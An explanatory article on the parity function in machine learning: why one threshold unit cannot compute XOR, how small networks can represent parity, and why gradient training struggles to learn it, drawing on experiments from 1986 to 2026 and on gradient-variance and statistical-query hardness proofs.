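# Why neural networks fail to learn parity, and how a few misclassified inputs survive training

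## What is the parity function, and what counts as learning it?

The parity function takes a string of bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Engineers have long used it to catch transmission errors. The sender adds one extra bit that makes the number of 1s even, so a receiver who counts an odd number knows that at least one bit flipped. Parity is also a standard hard problem in machine learning theory. A neural network is a function built from many simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed threshold or curve to the result. Training adjusts the weights to make the network's outputs match a set of examples. A small network can compute parity exactly, but networks that start from random weights often fail to learn it, and some that nearly succeed keep giving the wrong answer on a few inputs.

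For two bits, parity is the "exclusive or" of logic, XOR for short:

| x₁ | x₂ | parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

For three bits there are eight inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | number of 1s | parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
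| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Flipping any single bit changes the parity. If the bits are random, someone who knows all but one of them still has only an even chance of guessing the parity. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams argued in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that parity is difficult because the most similar inputs need opposite outputs, while the simplest networks tend to give similar outputs to similar inputs.

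Theorists usually write the same function with signs. They replace each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1, then multiply. Every −1 flips the sign of the product, so the product is −1 exactly when the number of 1s is odd. For example, the string 101 becomes (−1)(+1)(−1) = +1, which means even. In this notation, the parity of any chosen set of bits is the product of those bits alone.

### Full, hidden and sparse

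Let n be the number of input bits and k the number on which the answer depends. In full parity, k = n. In hidden-subset parity, the answer is the parity of an unknown subset S of the bits, and the learner has to work out S from examples. Each bit is either in S or not, so there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, including the empty one, whose parity is always 0. For n = 20 that is about a million, and for n = 100 about 10³⁰.

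Sparse parity is the hidden-subset problem with a small k. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses the usual formal version, in which k stays constant while n grows. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses a typical experimental set-up. It draws a secret k-element subset of positions once, generates uniformly random n-bit strings, and labels each string with the parity of its bits in that subset. The experiments used n = 400 with k = 2, n = 100 with k = 3, and n = 50 with k = 4. These settings give 79,800, 161,700 and 230,300 candidate subsets, few enough for a computer to try every one. The number of candidates grows roughly as nᵏ, so trying them all becomes impractical once k is large.

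Full parity is a single known function with no hidden subset to find, so a programmer could set the weights to a solution before training. A theorem that some method cannot learn hidden-subset parities therefore does not imply that the method cannot learn full parity. In *On Symmetry and Initialization for Neural Networks*, Nachum and Yehudayoff (2019) make this point about earlier hardness results, which cover most subsets but not necessarily the set of all n bits.

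### One threshold unit cannot compute XOR

The simplest possible network is a single linear threshold unit. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights and b is a constant, the bias, and it outputs 1 if the result is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of university lecture notes, gives two short proofs that no choice of w₁, w₂ and b produces XOR. The algebraic one starts from what the four rows of the table require:

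- 00 must give 0, so b < 0
- 01 must give 1, so w₂ + b ≥ 0
- 10 must give 1, so w₁ + b ≥ 0
- 11 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0. Adding the top and bottom lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, which contradicts the first inequality.

In the geometric proof, the four inputs are the corners of a square. A threshold unit divides the plane with a straight line and outputs 1 on one side and 0 on the other. XOR is 0 at both ends of one diagonal and 1 at both ends of the other. If a threshold unit computed XOR, the diagonals would lie on opposite sides of the line, which is impossible because they cross. XOR and its negation are the only two of the 16 functions of two bits that a threshold unit can't compute. It can't compute parity on more bits either, because a unit that did would compute XOR when all but two of the bits were held at 0.

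Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made such limits famous in their book *Perceptrons* (1969), which many people remember only for the XOR argument. Minsky later objected to that summary in an online comment. He wrote that the book's parity result concerns networks that already have a layer of units between input and output, and shows that some of those units must take input from every point of the image. *reading perceptron book*, an essay that works through the book's mathematics, reproduces the proof that at least one unit must do so.

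Suppose a network computes the parity of n bits using a layer of intermediate units that feeds one threshold unit, and each intermediate unit is connected to at most m of the bits. Reordering the bits doesn't change their parity, so the weighted sum at the output can be averaged over all reorderings and still fall on the correct side of the threshold. This average depends only on t, the number of 1s, and is a polynomial in t of degree at most m. The correct answer alternates as t goes from 0 to n, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. But a polynomial of degree m can cross a fixed level at most m times, so m must equal n. At least one intermediate unit must therefore be connected to every bit, no matter how many units there are or how they are weighted.

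### A network that counts

Units connected to every bit make the problem easy. For XOR, Rumelhart and colleagues add a single intermediate unit, or hidden unit, which outputs 1 only when both bits are 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2 × (hidden unit) then equals 0, 1, 1, 0 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, so an output unit with a threshold of 1/2 computes XOR.

For n bits, use n hidden units, h₁ to hₙ. Each one adds up all the input bits with weight 1. Unit hⱼ outputs 1 ("fires") when at least j of the bits are 1, which a threshold of j − 1/2 achieves. The output unit computes h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ and so on, with alternating signs, and outputs 1 if the total is above 1/2. With four bits:

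| number of 1s | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The input 1011, for example, has three 1s. Three is above the thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 but below 3.5, so the first three hidden units fire and the last does not, and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1. Five rows cover all 16 inputs because the hidden units respond only to the number of 1s. As that number rises, the units switch on one after another, starting with the lowest threshold, and stay on. *N-bit parity*, a recent re-run of the 1986 experiments, compares this pattern to a thermometer.

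*Breaking Through*, from the same lecture notes as the XOR proofs, includes a program that builds this network and checks it on every input for n = 2, 3, 4 and 5, with no errors. The network has (n + 1)² weights and biases, which is 25 for four bits and 10,201 for a hundred bits. A table of all hundred-bit inputs would have about 10³⁰ rows. Rumelhart and colleagues state that a network of this shape, with no direct connections from input to output, needs at least n hidden units. To compute the parity of a subset S of k bits, the network can use k hidden units, with the weights from all other bits set to zero.

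Networks without hard thresholds can represent parity too. Nachum and Yehudayoff prove that one hidden layer of 2n + 3 sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, can represent any function that depends only on the number of 1s. With ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise, 4n + 3 are enough. So when networks fail to learn parity, the cause is not that they are too small to represent it. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) notes both that full parity is easy to represent and that gradient descent cannot learn the class of parities in a number of steps polynomial in n.

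### Finding the hidden bits by algebra

Correctly labelled examples provide enough information to find the hidden subset S, so a lack of information does not explain the failure. We can describe S by n unknown bits c₁, …, cₙ, where cᵢ = 1 if bit i belongs to S. The label of an input x is then c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ modulo 2, which is the remainder after dividing the sum by 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. Each example gives one linear equation in the unknowns, and the system can be solved with school algebra.

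Take n = 3 and three examples:

- 110 has label 1, so c₁ + c₂ = 1
- 011 has label 1, so c₂ + c₃ = 1
- 111 has label 0, so c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0

Adding the equations from 110 and 111 cancels c₁ and c₂, which each appear twice, and leaves c₃ = 1. Then c₂ + c₃ = 1 gives c₂ = 0, and c₁ + c₂ = 1 gives c₁ = 1. The hidden subset is bits 1 and 3, and the learner now has the right answer for all eight inputs after seeing three.

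This procedure is Gaussian elimination. It fails only when the examples repeat information. If the third example had been 101, its equation would have been the sum of the other two and would have added nothing. With random examples, a few extra are usually enough to supply the missing information. Two different parities disagree on an input when the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets contain an odd number of 1s, which happens for exactly half of all inputs. Each random example therefore rules out any given wrong subset with probability 1/2. After n + 10 examples, the expected number of wrong subsets that fit all of them is less than 2ⁿ × 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁰⁾, or about 0.001. For 100 bits, the procedure needs about 110 examples and on the order of a million elementary operations.

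*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, presents parity as the standard example of a target that is easy to learn from the raw examples but hard to learn from averages over them alone. Gradient training is close to the second kind of learning. According to the same work, if even a modest share of the labels is wrong, Gaussian elimination combines bad equations with good ones until the errors swamp the answer, and no known algorithm learns this noisy parity efficiently.

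### What training does

Training only adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. It includes no instruction to count bits or solve equations. With squared error, an output of 0.9 where the target is 1 gives a loss of 0.01, and an output of 0.5 gives 0.25. The training loss is the average over the examples used in training. The population loss is the average over all possible inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.

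The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. The gradient at a location gives the direction and steepness of the slope. Gradient descent takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The learning rate sets the length of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time (32 in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*), which takes less computation but is noisier. With a hard threshold, a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Trained networks therefore use sigmoids, ReLUs or similar curves.

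A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops there. It may be the best solution, or it may be a local minimum, where no small change reduces the loss even though a better setting exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues note that a network of linear units without hidden layers has a bowl-shaped loss with one minimum, and that adding hidden units removes this guarantee.

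Or it may be a saddle point, from which some direction leads down. The example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* is the surface x² − y². At x = y = 0 the slope is zero in every direction, but the surface rises along x and falls along y. Gradient descent starting at y = 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies y by 1.2 at each step and reaches y = 1 in 38 steps. On the surface x² − y⁴, which also has a saddle at the origin, the same start and learning rate require more than a million steps because the surface near the origin is much flatter. On a graph of the loss, this looks like a plateau, a long stretch in which almost nothing changes, and it is hard to tell from a true local minimum using the graph alone. Dive into Deep Learning points out that the noise in SGD can sometimes knock the weights out of a local minimum.

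### Three standards of success

"The network learned parity" can mean at least three things.

The weakest sense of learning parity is that the network fits the examples it trained on. A large enough network can do this by memorizing the answers. In 2019, Nachum and Yehudayoff trained networks from random starting weights on the full parity of 20 bits. With a small sample, the training error could go to zero while the error on other inputs stayed large. For big networks, they describe that error as close to 1/2, the same as random guessing.

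A more useful standard is low error on fresh random inputs. Theorems usually state it with two tolerances, δ and ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, the trained network errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. Experimenters estimate this fraction by testing the network on random inputs. Nachum and Yehudayoff used 10,000. There are 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs, and if a network misclassified ten of them, a test of 10,000 would miss all ten about 90% of the time.

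The strictest standard is worst-case correctness, which requires the right answer on every possible input. All 16 four-bit inputs can be checked directly, but there are too many 100-bit inputs to check, so correctness has to be shown by an argument about the weights, like the one the table gives for the counting network. A network can have low average error and still fail this standard because of a single input. Without h₄, the four-bit counting network is wrong only on 1111, and without its last unit, the 100-bit version is wrong on one input out of about 10³⁰.

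Whether the standards differ in practice depends on how many of the possible inputs are used in training. Rumelhart and colleagues trained their four-bit network on all sixteen patterns, so fitting the examples meant being right on every input. With a hundred bits and a few thousand examples, a network can fit every example and still do no better than chance on the remaining inputs.

Gaussian elimination on clean labels always returns a parity. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so the error of its answer is either zero or 50%. A trained network can also compute functions that are not parities, including ones that match the correct parity on all but a few inputs.

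## What happens when a network is trained on parity?

### Training on every input

A 1986 chapter by Rumelhart and colleagues popularised backpropagation, which computes the gradient layer by layer, working backwards from the error at the output. They tried parity for n from 2 to 8, generally with one layer of sigmoid hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. They trained the networks on all 2ⁿ inputs, which is practical only when n is small.

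They print one four-bit solution in full. The network had four hidden units and was trained for 2,825 passes through the sixteen patterns at a learning rate of 0.5. It worked like the counting network described above, except that the number of hidden units that switched on equalled the number of 0s in the input rather than the number of 1s. They give no success rate for parity, but remark more generally that local minima were "quite rare" in their experience.

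Two years later, Tesauro and Janssens (1988), in *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, measured how training time grows with n. They used 2n hidden units, twice the minimum, because they expected the spare units to keep runs from getting stuck. They updated the weights after every pattern, and a run finished when every output was within 0.1 of the correct answer. They recorded any run that had not finished by a cutoff time as stuck in a local minimum. Training times varied by orders of magnitude from one random start to the next, so for n up to 5 they made 10,000 runs at each combination of settings. They looked for the learning rate, the scale of the starting weights and the momentum (the fraction of the previous step that carries over into the next) that gave the shortest average time.

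Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon University repeated the test with quickprop, his faster variant of backpropagation. For each weight, quickprop treats the loss as a parabola and uses the change in slope since the last step to jump towards the bottom. Fahlman lists both sets of results in *Parity*, an entry in a collection of benchmark problems. A "presentation" is one pattern shown once, and a "pass" is each of the 2ⁿ patterns shown once.

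| n | presentations, Tesauro and Janssens | passes, Tesauro and Janssens | passes, quickprop | restarts, quickprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 24 | 5.7 | 0 in 100 runs |
| 3 | 265 | 33 | 7.4 | 0 in 100 runs |
| 4 | 1,200 | 75 | 15.3 | 2 in 100 runs |
| 5 | 4,100 | 130 | 22.2 | 7 in 100 runs |
| 6 | 20,000 | 310 | 56.0 | 15 in 100 runs |
| 7 | 100,000 | 800 | 72.8 | 6 in 100 runs |
| 8 | 500,000 | 2,000 | 172.2 | 2 in 25 runs |

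In the 1988 results, the number of presentations grows roughly as 4ⁿ, because each added bit doubles the length of the table and about doubles the number of passes through it. Tesauro and Janssens call this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. They did not tune the settings for n = 7 and n = 8, and they put the accuracy of the training times for those two sizes at no better than 50%.

Tesauro and Janssens averaged the speeds of the runs (one divided by the training time) and inverted the result, so a run that never finishes counts as speed zero. If half the runs take 100 presentations and the other half never finish, this average is 200. Fahlman points out that it favours methods that do very well on some runs and very badly on others. For XOR at one fixed momentum, the share of runs that got stuck rose from about 1% to 13% as the learning rate increased.

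Fahlman used an ordinary average. When a run took too long (40 passes at n = 4, 250 at n = 8), he restarted it from new random weights and included the lost time in the total. His networks also used a different error function and a different sigmoid, so the table does not compare the training methods alone. Even so, the quickprop times grow by a factor of about 1.8 per bit.

*N-bit parity*, the 2026 re-run of the 1986 experiment, went back to n hidden units. It used five random starts for each n and allowed 60,000 passes:

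| n | runs that converged | median passes in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 252 |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 2,703 |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | 12,369 |
| 5 | 2 of 5 | 18,584 |
| 6 | 1 of 5 | 56,220 |
| 7 | 0 of 5 | – |

The score was better at n = 3 than at n = 2, which suggests that five starts are too few for a reliable rate. The set-up was also easier than the original in at least one way. It coded the inputs as −1 and +1, because in preliminary runs with 0 and 1 at most 30% converged for n of 4 or more. It also spread out the starting biases so that each hidden unit began with a different threshold. Even so, the four-bit network examined in detail on the page only partly learned to count. Two of its hidden units switched on or off as the number of 1s rose, and the other two responded most strongly to intermediate numbers.

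Newer components haven't removed the difficulty. Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026), in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds*, prove that n ReLU hidden units are enough for n-bit parity. They then trained networks with 10 and 16 hidden units on the complete table for every n up to 17, using Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The 10-unit network did not learn parity at every size up to 10 bits, and the 16-unit network did not reach 16 bits, though it did better overall. Some of these failures may have occurred because training stopped too early. It ended after at most 5,000 passes, and at n = 10 it ended sooner if the loss had not improved for 200 passes. The re-run's only success at six bits took more than ten times that maximum, although it used a different optimiser.

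### Leaving part of the table out

A network trained on the whole table can't be tested on unseen inputs. Thornton (1995), in *Parity*, objected that most reports of success with backpropagation had this flaw. He trained networks on 15 of the 16 four-bit patterns and tested them on the one he had left out. He used networks with 3 to 80 hidden units, and for each size he collected 20 runs that had fitted the 15 training patterns almost perfectly. These networks did much worse than chance on the missing pattern. Thornton (1996), in *Backpropagation Can't Do Parity Generalisation*, added that C4.5, a decision-tree learning program, gets the missing pattern wrong whichever of the 16 it is.

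Thornton starts his explanation with a property he calls statistical neutrality. In the full table, the two labels are equally likely whatever the value of any one bit. Tesauro and Janssens had already pointed out that the same is true for any set of fewer than n bits. A learner that looks for single bits, pairs or triples that tend to go with one label will therefore find none.

Removing a row upsets this balance, and always in the wrong direction. Suppose the missing input is 1111, whose label is 0.

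- Eight inputs start with 1, four with each label. Without 1111 there are seven, and four of them have label 1.
- Of the three remaining inputs that start with 11, two have label 1.
- The only remaining input that starts with 111 is 1110, which has label 1.

The same happens for any other choice of one, two or three positions: the rows that match the missing input there are more often labelled 1 than 0. A method that relies on correlations between some of the bits and the label will therefore predict 1, but the correct answer is 0. Thornton took the networks' worse-than-chance results as a sign that backpropagation mainly exploits such correlations. If the learner assumes that the target is a parity, Gaussian elimination can recover the right answer from the 15 rows.

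His conclusion that backpropagation reliably fails to generalise on parity was too broad. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks to compute the parity of a hidden subset containing half of the input bits. A three-layer ReLU network trained with Adam reliably learned the 16-bit problem from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all 16-bit strings. With ten times as many examples, it learned the 22-bit problem, although they covered only about 2% of the possible strings. Almost none of the test strings it classified correctly had appeared in training, so it can't have simply memorised the answers.

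Paren also trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and these did worse. The results for n = 18 show two different kinds of failure:

| training examples | training steps | accuracy on training set | accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

With the small set, the transformer memorised the examples and learned almost nothing about other strings. With the large set and the same number of steps, it could not fit the examples. Training for ten times as many steps fixed both problems, so in that case the network had only needed more training.

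In 1987, Tesauro's *Scaling Relationships in Back-Propagation Learning*, an earlier paper with the same main title, measured how long a network takes to fit a fixed set of 32-bit parity examples, without testing whether it generalised. For small sets, the time was consistent with a power of the number of examples. For larger sets, it rose sharply towards infinity at a critical size, which Tesauro linked to the network's storage capacity. This is consistent with memorisation, because a network that had learned the rule would fit further examples without more training. But a failure to fit many examples does not by itself show that the network is full, because Paren's transformer also failed to fit a large set at first and then learned the rule from it.

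### Fresh random examples

Drawing new random strings at every step rules out memorisation when n is large, because the network hardly ever sees the same string twice. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network this way on hidden-subset parity, including each bit in the subset with probability 1/2. The network had one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, several times more than it needs to represent any parity. The loss was the hinge loss, which is zero when the output has the correct sign by at least a fixed margin and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall.

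Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew. At about n = 30, training made no progress beyond random guessing in any reasonable time. Gaussian elimination would solve the same problem from about 40 examples. If the 4ⁿ trend from 1988 continued to 30 bits, training would take on the order of 10¹⁹ presentations. That estimate is weakly supported because the trend was measured on only two to eight bits.

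Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute the failure to the gradient, not to local minima or saddle points. They prove that the gradient carries almost no information about which subset is the right one. They also note that the difficulty comes from the random choice of subset, and that full parity is known to be solvable with a suitable LSTM, a type of network that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a memory.

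An ordinary deep network can fail on full parity too. In *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, Nye and Saxe (2018) built by hand a tree of sigmoid units that computes parity. The first stage computes the XOR of neighbouring bits, the next computes the XOR of neighbouring results, and so on until one answer is left. They added random noise to the weights and then trained the network with Adam on batches of 1,000 random inputs, using 100,000 batches in the 32-bit experiment. The error returned to zero when the noise was small but stayed high when there was more. Networks that started from typical random weights didn't learn parity at all.

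Nye and Saxe then made the problem easier by keeping only the connections that the hand-built solution uses, so training had to find only those weights. The network could now start somewhat further from the solution and still reach it, but typical random starts still failed. The results were similar for 16, 32, 64 and 128 bits. A shortage of data can't explain the failures at 16 bits, since 66 batches contain more inputs than there are 16-bit strings.

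Yet some networks can learn parity on more than 16 bits. In one of Paren's experiments, a ReLU network with only about 2,000 weights and biases reliably learned hidden-subset parities of up to 18 bits from freshly drawn examples. Nye and Saxe's networks were deeper, used sigmoids and had to learn the parity of all the bits instead of half of them. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

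Fresh data also contains more repeats when n is small. Paren's training drew 2.56 million strings in total, about ten times the number of possible 18-bit strings but only about a quarter of one percent of the number of possible 30-bit strings. The transformer failed on fresh data from n = 12 upwards. There are only 4,096 strings of 12 bits, so each must have appeared in training about 600 times.

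### The learning curve

Successful runs tend to learn parity late and abruptly. In the four-bit run that *N-bit parity* plots, the loss stays near 0.125 for about 1,500 passes. The loss is half the squared error, so a network that outputs 0.5 for every input scores 0.125. The loss then drops, levels off twice more and drops again. Accuracy climbs in steps as the output for one pattern after another crosses to the correct side of 0.5, and all 16 patterns are right after 2,308 passes. The size of the weights barely changes on the plateau and grows quickly once the loss begins to fall.

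Similarly, in the sparse parity experiments in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, the test error under plain gradient descent stays flat for a very long time before it falls. Researchers call such a late jump in test accuracy "grokking", especially when the network fitted its training examples long before.

A network can improve at parity during training and then get worse. Ma (2026), in *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States*, trained a transformer on 963 of the 2,048 possible 11-bit strings. It had to output the parity of the first bit, the first two bits, the first three and so on, which breaks the problem into small steps. Ma counted a string as correct only if all 11 outputs were right. In 24 of 30 runs, the network exceeded 80% accuracy on the strings it had not trained on and later fell back, all within 220 passes. In 20 of those 24 it recovered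 before training ended, so whether the network appeared to have learned parity depended on when Ma tested it.

Because the plateau is long, some of the runs that Tesauro and Janssens counted as stuck in a local minimum may only have needed more time. The same may be true of the runs that Fahlman restarted and those that failed at 60,000 passes in the re-run.

The experiments don't explain what keeps the weights on the plateau or why the wait grows so fast with n. The 2017 explanation doesn't cover Nye and Saxe's failures on full parity. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) address this gap in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. They prove that gradient descent with small random perturbations fails to train a ReLU network with one hidden layer on any fixed parity that involves enough bits.

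The early studies also don't report how wrong the unfinished networks were. Tesauro and Janssens required every output to be within 0.1 of its target, so a four-bit network that got 15 of the 16 patterns right counted as stuck, just like one that got eight right. They suspected that this requirement was partly why training took so long. They guessed that reaching some fixed accuracy below 100% would still take exponentially long, but did not measure it.

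## Why does the gradient carry so little information about parity?

In the hidden-subset problem, the gradient of the loss points in almost the same direction whichever subset is correct, because no two parities are correlated. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no information about which subset to learn.

### Any two parities are uncorrelated

In the parity problem, we can write every bit and every label as +1 or −1. The correlation of two functions is then the average of their product over all inputs. It is 1 if they always agree, −1 if they never agree, and 0 if they agree on exactly half of the inputs.

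Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, which is why each random example rules out about half of the wrong subsets. It also means their correlation is 0. If bits are written as +1 or −1, each parity is the product of the bits in its subset. Multiplying two parities cancels every bit that is in both subsets, and flipping any one of the remaining bits changes the sign of the product, so the product is +1 as often as −1.

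For n = 2 there are four parities:

| subset | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no bits | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| bit 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| bit 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| both bits | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Any two rows agree in two columns and disagree in the other two, so if we treat the rows as arrows in four-dimensional space, they are at right angles to each other. In general, the 2ⁿ parities give 2ⁿ perpendicular directions, the most possible in the space of functions on n bits. So, by Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of any function g's correlations with all the parities add up to the average of g².

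No single function can resemble many parities at once. If a network's answers are +1 or −1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to 1. A network that is right on 51% of inputs has a correlation of 0.02 with the target, and the square of that is 0.0004. The network can therefore reach 51% accuracy on at most 2,500 parities, out of about a billion when n = 30.

### The 2017 bound, step by step

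Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues applied this to the gradient. Let p(x) be the network's output on input x at its current weights, and let h(x) be the correct label. The loss is ½(p(x) − h(x))². Let gⱼ(x) be the rate at which the output on x changes when weight j changes.

1. Differentiate the loss with respect to weight j. The result, averaged over all inputs, is the average of (p(x) − h(x)) gⱼ(x).
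2. Split this into the average of p(x)gⱼ(x) minus the average of h(x)gⱼ(x). The first part does not involve h, so it is the same for every target.
3. The second part is the correlation of gⱼ with the target. Its squares over all 2ⁿ parities add up to the average of gⱼ², so the mean square for a randomly chosen parity is that average divided by 2ⁿ.
4. Add up the results for all the weights. Let G² be an upper bound on the sum of the averages of gⱼ², which measures how strongly the output responds to the weights. The gradient's mean squared distance from the part common to all targets is then at most G²/2ⁿ.

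The gradient's variance over the choice of target is its mean squared distance from its average. The mean squared distance from any other fixed point is at least as large, so the variance is also at most G²/2ⁿ.

The theorem assumes uniformly random inputs and an output that is differentiable in the weights. Depth, width and architecture affect the bound only through G. The theorem also covers losses that depend on the product of output and label and have slope at most 1, such as the hinge loss in the 2017 experiment. Because there are only two possible labels, the gradient of such a loss again splits into a part without h and a part proportional to h. The bound is G²/N for any family of N uncorrelated targets, so it is much weaker for sparse parity, where N is far smaller than 2ⁿ.

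Each of the 2ⁿ possible subsets of the input bits has its own loss landscape. These landscapes have their lowest points in different places, but at any given location nearly all of them have nearly the same slope.

### How small the signal is at 30 bits

For n = 30, the typical deviation from the common gradient is at most G divided by the square root of 2³⁰, which is G/32,768. Detecting a deviation of that size requires a gradient accurate to about 15 binary digits, or between four and five decimal digits. Single-precision numbers, with 24 significant binary digits, are precise enough to record it, but half-precision numbers, with 11, are not.

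Rounding alone therefore does not explain why the 2017 network made no progress at 30 bits. Sampling noise is a much bigger obstacle. While the outputs are still small, estimating the gradient from b random examples gives SGD an error of roughly G/√b. For a batch of 32, that is about G/6, more than five thousand times the signal. Shrinking the noise to the size of the signal would take a batch of about 2ⁿ examples, as many as there are inputs.

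| n | typical deviation, as a share of G | binary digits needed | examples needed per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/32 | 5 | about 1,000 |
| 20 | 1/1,024 | 10 | about 1 million |
| 30 | 1/32,768 | 15 | about 1 billion |
| 50 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 25 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 50 | about 10³⁰ |

The argument so far covers one gradient at one setting of the weights. To extend it to a whole training run, suppose that each gradient may be off by up to G/1,024. At n = 30, at most one target in 1,024 can shift the gradient by more than that. For all the others, the common gradient is within the allowed error, so the weights can take exactly the same step. The next step starts from the same weights, and the argument repeats. As n grows, the share of targets for which this fails at each step shrinks exponentially, so it takes exponentially many steps to separate the targets. Training on any of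 the remaining targets gives the same final network, which can resemble only a few of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a 2016 theorem by Ohad Shamir for the formal version, in which the errors can be much smaller than machine precision.

### Learning from averages

The argument builds on older work on statistical queries, which Michael Kearns introduced. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm learns by submitting queries about the data and never receives individual examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a query as a function Φ(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1. The algorithm gets back a number within a tolerance τ of the average of Φ over the data, and it can choose each query based on earlier answers. For example, it can query the average of bit 3 times the label.

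Few parities noticeably affect the answer to any one query. Since y is either +1 or −1, every query has the form A(x) + y·B(x). The average of A does not depend on the target. The average of y·B(x) is the correlation of B with the target parity, and the squares of these correlations, summed over all possible target parities, add up to at most 1. So at most 1/τ² parities can shift the answer by more than τ. For every other parity, the average of A is a valid reply, so the query rules none of them out.

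With n = 100 and a tolerance of one in a million, each query eliminates at most 10¹² of the roughly 10³⁰ candidate subsets, so finding the right one can take on the order of 10¹⁸ queries.

Kearns (1998) showed that no SQ algorithm can learn parities with polynomially many queries and a tolerance that shrinks only polynomially in n. Avrim Blum and colleagues (1994) analysed function classes in general by their statistical dimension, which is roughly the largest number of nearly uncorrelated functions in the class. The statistical dimension of parities is 2ⁿ.

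Gradient descent on the population loss fits this description. Each component of the gradient is the average of a function of x and y, so after rescaling it is one query, and limited numerical precision corresponds to the tolerance. A network with a million weights trained for a million steps makes 10¹² queries, a millionth of the number in the 100-bit example.

In the SQ framework, the error in each answer can be the worst possible. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a similar result with ordinary random noise. Their result covers networks of polynomial size, with any architecture and starting weights, trained on the exact population gradient plus a little Gaussian noise. If the noise has variance at least 2^(−n/10), and the number of steps, learning rate and derivative sizes are all at most 2^(n/10), the network's accuracy on a random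 hidden-subset parity stays below 1/2 + 2^(−n/10) for all large enough n.

The formula describes how the number of steps grows with n. At n = 100, 2^(n/10) is only 1,024, so the formula would not rule out a run of 2,000 steps. Abbe and Sandon also point out that the same tiny amount of noise in the labels would be harmless, because Gaussian elimination could round it away, so the failure comes from how gradient descent uses the data.

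### What single examples change

Each labelled example gives a linear equation for the hidden subset. Averaging the gradient over all inputs cancels almost all the information in these equations, but the gradient from a single example still depends on that example's input and label. The gradient-variance theorem does not apply to single-example gradients, and some networks can learn parity from them.

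Abbe and Sandon proved that if some algorithm learns a class of functions in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, then SGD with one example per step can train some polynomial-size network to almost the same accuracy. The network's starting weights do not depend on which function in the class is the target.

The network is essentially a computer built out of weights, and training it on parity in effect makes SGD run Gaussian elimination. Some parts carry out the steps of the algorithm and are arranged so that SGD leaves them unchanged. Other parts act as memory. To store something, the network produces an output that makes the next gradient step change particular weights by the right amount. A correct prediction causes no update and so stores nothing. The general construction solves this with extra random bits, but for parity it doesn't need them because it can restrict itself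 to examples with one of the two labels.

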